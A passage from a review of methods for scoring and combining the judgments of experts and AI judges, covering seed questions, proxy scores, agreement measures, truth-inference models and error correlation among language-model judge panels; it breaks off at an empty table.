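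Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016) drew the seed questions for *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* from related subjects, including food supply, child mortality, sanitation, disease surveillance and published reviews. One question asked what share of its vegetables the most import-dependent region imported in 2010. Another asked what rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections in the European Union a forthcoming report would give for 2012. They chose a wide range of topics to suit experts from different backgrounds.

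*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of the 72 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, or about 6%, compared with the usual 29% in other studies. Combining the experts with equal weights brought statistical accuracy to an acceptable level, but average informativeness was only 0.51, compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Weighting them by performance raised informativeness to 1.14 and kept statistical accuracy acceptable in all but one of the 112 panels with distinct memberships.

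Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 69% of those panels, compared with 97% of other recent studies. Both figures are based on scores on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the compromises that such a large study required. The experts could not meet, the study ran in five languages, and neither the experts nor the interviewers had used the method before.

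The seeds may also have contributed, because a specialist in one parasite may know little about vegetable imports. Ignorance alone should not lower statistical accuracy, since an expert who knows little can give a wide range. But many of these experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and those with narrower ranges tended to have lower statistical accuracy. The scores therefore show that most of the experts were overconfident about neighbouring subjects, but they do not show how well the experts understood the routes of infection. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* (Sapp, Amaya and colleagues, 2022) later used the same method for Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda.

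### Two panels on the Great Lakes

Seeds can match some targets much better than others. Colson and Cooke describe a 2012 study by Rothlisberger and colleagues of the harm done by species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seeds about commercial fishing, angling, wildlife watching and the costs of using lake water in 2006, before government agencies had published the figures. The 41 targets included the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in 2006 and 2025 if the species had never arrived.

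The experts' statistical accuracy ranged from about 0.000000001 to 0.45. Performance weighting gave all the weight to two experts and had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weighting. The two methods gave similar medians for the harm, but the 90% ranges from equal weighting were 34% wider on average.

The seed questions closely resemble the forecasts for 2025, which an assessor can check against the actual figures as agencies publish them. Nobody can observe what the figures would have been without the invasive species. An expert could estimate the 2006 fish catch from recent trends without knowing how those species had affected it, but the study's main result, a loss of about $138 million a year, depends on that knowledge.

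Another panel considered what would happen if Asian carp invaded Lake Erie. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists the panel's 15 seed questions, of which 14 were about the biomass and diets of fish already in the lake and one was about a recent catch of Asian carp elsewhere. Nine of the 11 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, an unusually high share.

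Three of the experts had nearly equal combined scores of 0.68, 0.67 and 0.65. The optimised cutoff gave all the weight to the one who scored 0.65, because a cutoff excludes experts by statistical accuracy alone and this expert had the highest, at 0.76. Removing any one seed question did not change this result. But the panel's forecast of the invasion then came from one person, although several others had done about as well on the seeds.

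### The Great Barrier Reef study

Hemming and colleagues reanalysed a study in which researchers could check the experts' answers against later observations. Fifty-eight volunteers in eight groups had answered 13 questions by email about upcoming monitoring of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. The questions resembled those that managers ask when assessing risks to the reef.

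Once the monitoring results arrived, the groups' equally weighted estimates were often closer to the truth than the median expert's. Some individuals did better than their group, but nobody could have identified them in advance from their experience or reputation.

The reanalysis then used the 13 answers as seeds. Of the 58 experts, 23 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. The typical group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.60 with the best form of performance weighting. The typical statistical accuracy was 0.36 in both cases, so the improvement came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the best estimates under optimised weights were less accurate than the median expert's.

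Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve a forecast. Their study used the same 13 answers to set the weights and to measure the result, so it shows how well the experts predicted real events but not whether their weights would transfer to other questions.

It also revealed a technical problem with counts. The true answer to two questions was zero, and some experts had correctly given zero as their estimate. The Classical Model requires an expert's three percentiles to have different values, so the analysts replaced these zeros with positive numbers as small as 0.00001. The true value of zero then fell below every expert's range and counted as a miss. Changing the two true values from 0 to 0.000011 raised the typical statistical accuracy of the equal-weighted forecasts from 0.36 to more than 0.53.

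### Timing and closeness of the seeds

| Study | Subject of the seeds | Subject of the targets | Experts above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Erie | Fish already in the lake | Effects of a new fish | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Great Barrier Reef | Upcoming monitoring results | Same questions | 23 of 58 (40%) |
| Ice sheets | Known quantities from glaciology | Ice loss up to 2300 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Food-borne disease | Related health and food statistics | Routes of infection | 4 of 72 (6%) |

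Of the four studies, experts did worst in the WHO's, where the seed questions were furthest from many of their specialities. Four studies are too few to show that this distance caused the low scores, but the lack of face-to-face meetings cannot be the whole explanation, because the reef experts answered by email and did better. High scores on familiar questions are not evidence that experts will do well on different ones. The Lake Erie experts knew the lake's existing fish well, but the seed questions barely tested whether they could predict the effects of a new species.

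Seed questions about the past are the easiest to find, but experts may remember the answers or look them up. Hemming and colleagues mention another remote study in which experts discovered the sources of the data. Experts can't look up the outcome of a future event, but the assessor has to wait for it. Even on the closely monitored Great Barrier Reef, questions that new data would settle within three to six months were difficult to find.

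A figure that someone has measured but not yet published, like those in the Great Lakes seeds, avoids both problems. But it tests forecasting less well, because experts can estimate last year's figure without predicting how things will change.

### Protocols without performance weights

Several widely used protocols do not weight experts by their scores on seed questions. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons, see everyone else's, and revise their own over several rounds. If they still disagree, the assessor can average their answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgments and then discuss them with a facilitator. They try to agree on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance covers the Sheffield approach,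 Delphi and the Classical Model, so an assessor can follow it with or without seed questions.

The reef study used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make final private estimates, which usually get equal weight. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate, then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Earlier research found that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles.

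These protocols save the work of finding seeds, checking them and scoring the answers. Hemming and colleagues note that equal weighting works for any kind of estimate, and that groups of 5 to 12 people usually get most of the benefit. They leave decision-makers to judge whether performance weighting is worth the extra time. That time may be justified for the Great Lakes, where the fisheries are very valuable and mismanagement could lead to lawsuits.

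Experts may also resist being tested, especially if a low score could embarrass them. The Lake Erie study names its experts but lists their scores in a different order, so readers can't match scores to names. Analysts may also avoid performance weights because they doubt that good seed questions exist. This doubt is strongest for questions about events like the collapse of an ice sheet.

Colson and Cooke warn that protocols that rely on discussion can fail to overcome bad group dynamics, such as a dominant member swaying the others. Without known answers, the assessor also cannot tell whether the final ranges are too narrow. In the reef study, averaging the ends of the experts' ranges produced 90% ranges that typically contained only 77% of the true values. Averaging the experts' whole distributions, also with equal weights, raised this to 85%.

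An assessor can therefore use seed questions to choose between ways of combining experts' judgments without using them to weight individual experts. Hemming and colleagues see this kind of check as the main benefit of seed questions, even when equal weighting gives the best forecast.

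## Tests in which the answers were revealed afterwards

An assessor who scores judges by agreement can't check those scores on questions that nobody can answer, but researchers can test the method on questions with known answers. They first score the judges without using the answers, then check whether the judges with the best scores were also the most accurate.

Researchers can use the same data to cross-validate seed scores, by scoring each judge on half of the questions and checking how well that score predicts accuracy on the other half. They usually measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if the score predicts accuracy perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing. An agreement score doesn't use the answers, so they can also test it on the same questions they used to calculate it.

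### Past accuracy and proxy scores in one tournament

The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses the Good Judgment Project's tournament, in which volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed 515 people who worked alone and had made at least two forecasts on each of ten or more questions. They had done so on an average of 43 of the tournament's 481 questions. The median question stayed open for 81 days.

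Some questions are harder than others, so Atanasov and Himmelstein compared each forecaster with others who answered the same question. They averaged the forecaster's Brier score over the days the question was open, subtracted the group's average, and divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a forecaster with 0.20 would score −1, which is one standard deviation better than average.

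They then split each forecaster's questions into two random halves, computed measures on one half, and correlated them with accuracy on the other. The proxy score was the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's combined forecast at the time. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 |
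| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Average size of updates | 0.45 |
| Frequency of updates | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best guide, and the proxy score was the best of the measures that need no answers. People who changed their forecasts often and in small steps also tended to be more accurate.

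Both top figures understate how well the scores identify skill, because accuracy on about 20 questions is partly luck. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the accuracy measure's reliability, here √0.74. The estimated correlation with long-run accuracy is then 0.86 for past accuracy and 0.70 for proxy scores.

The gap is smaller if the assessor only wants to know who is right about a particular set of questions, because proxy scores can come from those questions, while seed scores have to come from others. When Atanasov and Himmelstein measured proxy scores and accuracy on the same half of the questions, the correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.74 correlation between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other.

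An assessor can also combine past accuracy with proxy scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted a regression that drops any measure that adds too little to the prediction. When they gave it accuracy on half the questions and proxy scores from first forecasts on the other half, it kept both kinds of measure. In each of two runs, the proxy score had about as much weight as the two retained measures of past accuracy combined. Among forecasters equally close to the crowd, the regression favoured those whose first forecasts were more extreme. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that this effect might disappear if the crowd's forecast were pushed further from 50%.

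### Choosing between two forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues tested how often a proxy score picks the better of two forecasters. In data from the tournament's third year, they found 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew a set of 30 questions and used the outcomes to decide who had done better. They then tried to predict that winner from a separate set of up to 30 questions. With 30 questions in the second set, the proxy score picked the same winner 65% of the time, compared with 71% for scoring against real outcomes.

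Neither figure can get close to 100%, because the winner on 30 questions isn't always the better forecaster. If a set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability c, two separate sets will agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

The two sets agreed 71% of the time, which implies that c is about 82%. The same reasoning implies that the proxy score was right about 73% of the time. Both estimates are probably a little high, because the calculation treats every pair as equally easy to separate, but some pairs must have been nearly tied.

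With four or fewer questions, the proxy score did slightly better than real outcomes. A single outcome gives the better score to whichever forecaster was closer to 0% or 100% on the right side, which is often luck, while the crowd's forecast is less erratic. Real outcomes became the better guide as the number of questions grew, because luck averages out but the crowd's biases remain. When Witkowski and colleagues computed proxy scores on the same 30 questions that decided the winner, agreement rose to 71%. The proxy score on those questions was therefore as good a guide to the winner as real outcomes on 30 other questions.

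Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, used far fewer questions. They asked 175 people recruited online to forecast 11 events, including the 2020 US presidential election and the price of Bitcoin. Each person forecast every event five times over several weeks. People's average proxy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their accuracy. The researchers also divided the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, proxy scores on one group had a correlation of about 0.43 with accuracy on the other, and accuracy on the first group had only a slightly higher correlation.

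The proxy scores were more useful for filtering out people who made large errors than for separating good forecasters from excellent ones. One person with a top proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. But groups of top scorers were no more accurate than the full crowd, so the method's advantage is needing fewer judges.

Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scoring rules, which are designed to correct for the crowd's bias, did slightly better than proxy scores across 14 data sets. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that those experiments did little to distinguish between the mechanisms they tested. The main comparison could not include the Bayesian truth serum or reciprocal scoring, because the tournament did not collect the extra predictions they require.

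### Forecasters who know something the crowd doesn't

Suppose 19 people give an event a 60% chance and a twentieth, who has better information, gives it 100%. The average is 62%, so the twentieth person gets the worst proxy score.

If the event happens, the average forecast of all 20 people has a squared error of 0.144 (0.38²). Without the twentieth person, the error would be 0.160 (0.40²), so including that person improved the forecast. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, call this difference a judge's contribution. They tested the measure on 1,233 judges who forecast 104 current events. Weighting judges by their past contributions gave better forecasts than weighting them equally or by each judge's accuracy alone.

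An assessor choosing a panel may care more about what each judge adds than about who is most accurate, because 19 accurate judges who always agree are little more useful than one. Contribution scores measure what each judge adds, but they require known answers, so agreement between judges cannot replace seed questions for this purpose.

### Credentials and self-ratings

Without a track record, people usually judge competence by experience, reputation or confidence. These predicted accuracy poorly in the tournament. Neither an advanced degree nor self-rated expertise was related to accuracy, although the self-ratings were extremely consistent, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two halves of the questions. The knowledge tests predicted accuracy a little better, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.24 in individual seasons.

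The same pattern appears in other groups that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed. In two studies of forecasts in the life sciences, researchers' citation records correlated with their accuracy at 0.00 and 0.15. Physicians who worked on a clinical trial were slightly worse than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, though the difference was not significant. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, those who were more in demand as advisers and commentators tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

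These results compare people who had already chosen, or been chosen, to make forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140 would find little correlation between IQ and accuracy. Likewise, the figures show that credentials are a poor way to rank people within such a group, but not that someone with no training could assess a technical report as well as a specialist.

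Confidence ratings may be more informative when people make them about a particular answer they have already given. In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (2012), Lee, Steyvers and colleagues asked 70 students to put lists in order, such as US presidents by date and American football teams by their final position that season. The students rated their knowledge beforehand and their confidence in each answer afterwards.

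A latent-variable model then estimated each student's expertise from the lists alone. In the model, everyone has a noisy impression of the same underlying order, and experts' impressions are less noisy.

| Task | Rating before | Rating after | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| US holidays | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Countries by area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
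| Football teams | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The figures are the sizes of the correlations with accuracy. The model did better than self-ratings on all eight tasks, including three not shown here. Its lowest correlation, 0.40, was for predicting the order in which contestants would leave a television show. All but one of the students gave themselves the lowest possible rating on that task, so self-ratings could not distinguish between those students.

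### Transfer across time and subject

A random split is an easy test of transfer, because real seeds are often older than the targets or come from a neighbouring subject.

Accuracy carries over less well from one year to the next. In the same tournament, forecasters' rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. These rankings used a somewhat different score, so the passage of time may not explain the whole drop from 0.74.

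Tetlock's study is one of the few to compare the same experts on different kinds of question. Atanasov and Himmelstein report the correlations for calibration and for discrimination, the ability to assign higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

| Comparison | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |

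These correlations suggest that calibration transfers to some extent. An expert who is well calibrated about next year is more likely than others to be well calibrated about the more distant future. But short-term calibration accounts for only about 28% (0.53²) of the variation in long-term calibration, and calibration within the specialty accounts for about 15% of the variation in calibration outside it.

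Some of the shortfall is due to noise in the scores. If each calibration score had a reliability of 0.67, as in the tournament, the corrected correlations would be about 0.79 between short-term and long-term questions and 0.58 between the two kinds of subject. These estimates are rough, because Tetlock's scores may have been more or less reliable than that. The correlations also measure only whether the same experts are better calibrated on both sets of questions, not how overconfident all the experts are about the distant future.

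Budescu and Chen argue that weighting the judges equally may become better as the seed questions become less like the target questions, because it preserves the panel's diversity. Tetlock's figures suggest that a change of subject could matter more than a longer time horizon.

### Agreement among doctors

The institute's judges give verdicts rather than probabilities. Kurvers and colleagues tested decision similarity, which is a judge's average agreement with the other judges, on four sets of yes-or-no judgments.

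| Judges | Questions | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 tournament forecasters | 94 world events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of a general-knowledge study | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

The correct answers in the medical tests did not depend on the doctors being tested. A mammogram counted as showing cancer if the woman received a diagnosis within 12 months, and as healthy if she remained free of cancer for two years. A panel of pathologists determined the answers for the skin lesions by examining tissue samples.

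Kurvers and colleagues measured the doctors' accuracy as the average of sensitivity and specificity. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so a radiologist's agreement with colleagues depended mostly on the women without cancer. A radiologist who missed many cancers could still agree with the others most of the time, which may be one reason for the weaker correlation.

Those correlations use the same cases to measure similarity and accuracy. In another test, Kurvers and colleagues selected the judges with the highest similarity on one set of cases and measured their accuracy on another set. The selected judges were more accurate than average in all four data sets, and about 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify them.

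The method worked because accurate judges gave similar answers, while inaccurate judges made different errors. The method can give wrong results when a subgroup of judges makes especially similar errors, but Kurvers and colleagues found no sign of such subgroups in these data.

Similarity also failed on what Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases, which most judges got wrong. On those cases, the judges who agreed most with the others were no more likely to be right. The method identified judges who were accurate overall, but not those who could solve the hardest cases.

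### Dawid–Skene against majority vote

AI developers often pay online workers to label text and images, with several workers labelling each item. Researchers can compare the labels a latent-variable model infers with experts' labels.

*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) tested truth-inference models against a simple majority vote on ten real data sets. On average, most of the models did worse than the vote, including Dawid–Skene and its relatives, which estimate a full confusion matrix for each worker.

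Majority vote is hard to beat when there are plenty of good workers. If five workers are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 99% of the time, which leaves a model almost nothing to correct. The model also has to estimate many error rates, and mistakes in those estimates can lead it to overturn correct majorities. Li and colleagues say that the models help mainly when each item has three or fewer labels, or when many workers are careless or dishonest.

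*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes one case that favours each method. Dawid–Skene is more accurate when a few experts are outnumbered by people who answer at random. Suppose three experts are each right 90% of the time and 20 other workers guess. A majority vote of all 23 would be right 70% of the time, while a model that identified the experts and ignored everyone else would be right 97% of the time.

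Dawid–Skene performs worse when workers are expert in only one type of item, because it gives them a high weight on every item, including the types they know nothing about. A research institute could have this problem if some of its judges understood statistics and others understood laboratory work.

Li and colleagues' own method was the only one to beat majority vote by a statistically significant margin. In its basic form, it gives each worker a single weight:

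weight = (a + number of labels) / (b + sum of squared errors)

The model measures errors against its current estimate of the truth. The constant a acts like earlier labels and b like earlier mistakes, and b is no larger than a. If a is 10 and b is 2, a worker with 40 labels gets a weight of 10 if their squared error is 3, and about 3.3 if it is 13. No worker's weight can fall below 1, so every worker's labels count. The method estimates much less about each worker than Dawid–Skene does, which may explain why it did better.

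*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) concluded that there was still no dominant way to infer true labels. These benchmarks also test the inferred labels rather than the estimates of each worker's competence. A model could rank the workers perfectly and still produce labels no more accurate than the majority vote, if the majority was already right.

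### Surprisingly popular answers

The surprisingly popular rule is designed for questions that most people get wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested it in experiments that produced seven data sets. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that the majority was right on 58% to 76% of the questions in these sets. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the rule as more accurate on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, where majority vote and decision similarity both fail.

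The rule can also select the wrong answer on easy questions. Suppose 100 judges assess a report that is obviously sound, and 95 pass it while five fail it through carelessness. If the judges predicted on average that 98% would pass it, they expected only 2% to fail it. Since 5% did, "fail" is more popular than predicted, and the rule wrongly selects it. The theory's ideal respondents would expect a few careless verdicts, but real judges may not. An assessor could reduce this risk by using the rule only when the vote is fairly close.

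Small panels are another difficulty, because a single careless judge can decide the result. On the institute's panel of five, one changed verdict moves the vote by 20 percentage points. If the judges predict that 70% of the panel will pass a report, "pass" is surprisingly popular with four votes (80%) and surprisingly unpopular with three (60%).

Dizikes (2017), in *Scholars show new method of harvesting crowd wisdom*, mentions grading research proposals as a possible use of the rule. Proposals rarely have an answer that can be revealed later, so success on factual questions is only indirect evidence that the rule would work on proposals.

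### Questions that never resolve

All of these tests used questions whose answers the researchers could eventually obtain, and crowds that were usually right. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* also covers seven data sets from forecasting tournaments, in which the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions. The proxy score's correlation of 0.60 comes from one of those tournaments. Nobody can calculate the majority's success rate on questions that never resolve, and it could be much lower.

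When a whole panel makes the same errors, similarity scores can fail to identify the best judge. Suppose the members of a panel all give the same answers on 100 reports and are right about 90. One new judge is right about all 100. Another makes the panel's ten mistakes and ten more. Both agree with the panel on 90 reports, so they get the same similarity score, although the second is only 80% accurate.

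Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, used simulations to show that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate, provided their estimates are independent and unbiased. Those conditions are plausible when people estimate the size of a city, because their mistakes vary, but less plausible when specialists may all rely on the same mistaken premise.

Tournament forecasters also expected their answers to be checked. They competed on accuracy and could see their scores, which gave them a reason to work hard and a chance to learn from mistakes. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that the results may differ when people have no such incentive. Judges who never find out whether they were right may start giving the answers their colleagues accept, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

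Seed questions also lose some of their advantage when the targets never resolve. The correlation of 0.74 came from seeds and targets that were alike in every respect. Seeds have known answers, so they must differ from unresolved targets in at least that way, and Tetlock's lower correlations may be a better guide. The tests don't show which approach loses more.

An institute could repeat this kind of test on its own seed questions by scoring its judges on agreement and then comparing those scores with the judges' accuracy. But it would need many judges. With 20, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.82. With the five judges on the institute's panel, the interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.97, which is too wide to show whether agreement is a good guide to accuracy or a misleading one.

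## Panels of AI judges measured against known labels

Researchers can test AI judges on items that already have labels by hiding the labels and comparing the judges' verdicts with them. Some labels are ground truth, such as the answer key of an exam or the outcome of a forecast event. Others are human opinion, such as the answer most annotators chose, and a judge that disagrees with that answer is not necessarily wrong.

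### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct, so these labels are human opinion. Measured against them, the models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

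If the judges had made independent errors at these rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs, and there would probably have been no pair that all nine got wrong (the expected number is 0.04). In fact, all nine were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51.

To measure this dependence, Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a string of ones and zeros and correlated the strings for every pair of judges. The average correlation, r, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts it into an effective number of votes. Suppose each of k judges has an error indicator with variance v, so that any two have a covariance of rv. The average of the k indicators then has the variance

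[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent judges has a variance of v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so a panel with this average correlation would be worth at most 2.6 independent votes, however many judges it had.

The formula describes how precisely the panel estimates an average, not how often its majority is right. In the earlier example, every judge gets the easy half of the reports right and has an independent 60% chance of being right on each hard one. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which limits the panel to four effective votes, but a large enough panel would still have a correct majority on nearly every report. Adding judges doesn't help when most of them favour the same wrong answer, and on Kohli's 51 pairs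 no judge voted correctly.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of correctness than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli's judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent errors at the same rates, fewer than 0.2% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Some of this correlation could come from pairs that are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed about equally, which left an average correlation of only 0.06. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a language model. The labels could also contribute to the correlation, since the most common answer may not be the only reasonable one. Yet on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

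Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of items. RewardBench consists of pairs of chatbot answers, and its makers marked one answer in each pair as better.

| Items | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
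| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Choice of answer (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge beat the vote on three of the four sets, but Kohli needed the labels to know which judge was best. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

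Other panels give similar figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, so their ten votes carry as much information as 3.5 independent votes. If the panel casts 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers, they carry about as much information as 351 independent votes. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent should be 1.7 times as wide.

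Varying the prompt adds less to a panel than varying the model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

Asking one model repeatedly helps least. Yang and colleagues sampled verdicts from small Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated samples. At 0.95, five samples are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one sample to 48.2% with five.

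### Whether errors become more alike as models improve

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice exams, whose answer keys come much closer to ground truth. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

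More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies share wrong answers at a rate of 60%, and that the rate rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a one standard deviation increase in both models' accuracy adds about five points.

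Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does. Chance agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Observed agreement uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

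But neither measure accounts for the difficulty of individual questions. Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, and when one of those has a tempting wrong option, two strong models could choose it independently. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with an item response model that estimates a difficulty for every answer option. Most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

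This doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the questions' difficulties are estimated from the same models' answers. If every model on a leaderboard learned the same mistake, the question would be rated as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but excess correlation appeared when they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of the questions can explain any pattern of shared errors.

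Shared errors violate the basic Dawid–Skene model's assumption of conditional independence whether they come from common training data or from hard questions. The cause does matter when choosing another judge. A model with different training could correct some of the errors that come from common training data, but another judge of similar ability will probably also fail on the hard questions.

Forecasting questions have indisputable outcomes, but the evidence from them is weaker than it first appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently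 pick random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, will have errors that correlate at 0.80.

### Combining ratings without labels

If weighting the judges makes a panel's combined answers more accurate, the weights probably reflect real differences in competence. Ahn tested AGORA, which weights judges by their estimated discrimination, on three sets of human ratings: experts' ratings of news summaries (SummEval), annotators' ratings of chatbot replies (Topical-Chat), and professionals' scores for translations (WMT22). Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from ten language models and measured the rank correlation between each panel's combined ratings and the human ones. Each cell of the table gives the result for samples of 50 items, then the result for the full set.

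| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Judge who agrees most with the others | 0.530 / 0.560 | 0.674 / 0.672 | 0.440 / 0.415 |
| Average without the judge who agrees least | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

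AGORA beat the plain average in at least 95% of the panels, but its average gain was at most 0.03. Simply dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved most of that gain on SummEval and WMT22, and about 30% of it on Topical-Chat. Using only the judge that agreed most with the others was riskier, since that judge did better than the average of all five on SummEval but clearly worse on Topical-Chat.

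AGORA treats everything the judges have in common as quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for other hidden factors, called confounders, such as a preference for long answers. One version, CARE-SVD, uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that influence many judges at once. It then treats the strongest of these factors as quality. Another version, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and extends the reasoning of the three-judge method to those groups.

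CARE-SVD therefore assumes that quality influences the judges' scores more than any confounder does. When that assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor that represents quality.

Panels of 11 to 20 small models judged items from 12 data sets, most of which have human ratings or preferences as labels. On all six sets with numerical ratings, the CARE-SVD method of combining the judges' ratings had a smaller average error than the alternatives. The largest reduction, 26.8% relative to a majority vote, was on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings. A majority vote is a crude way to combine numbers, and the reduction relative to a plain average was 9%.

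The other six sets ask for a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two answers. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

| Data set | Majority vote | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
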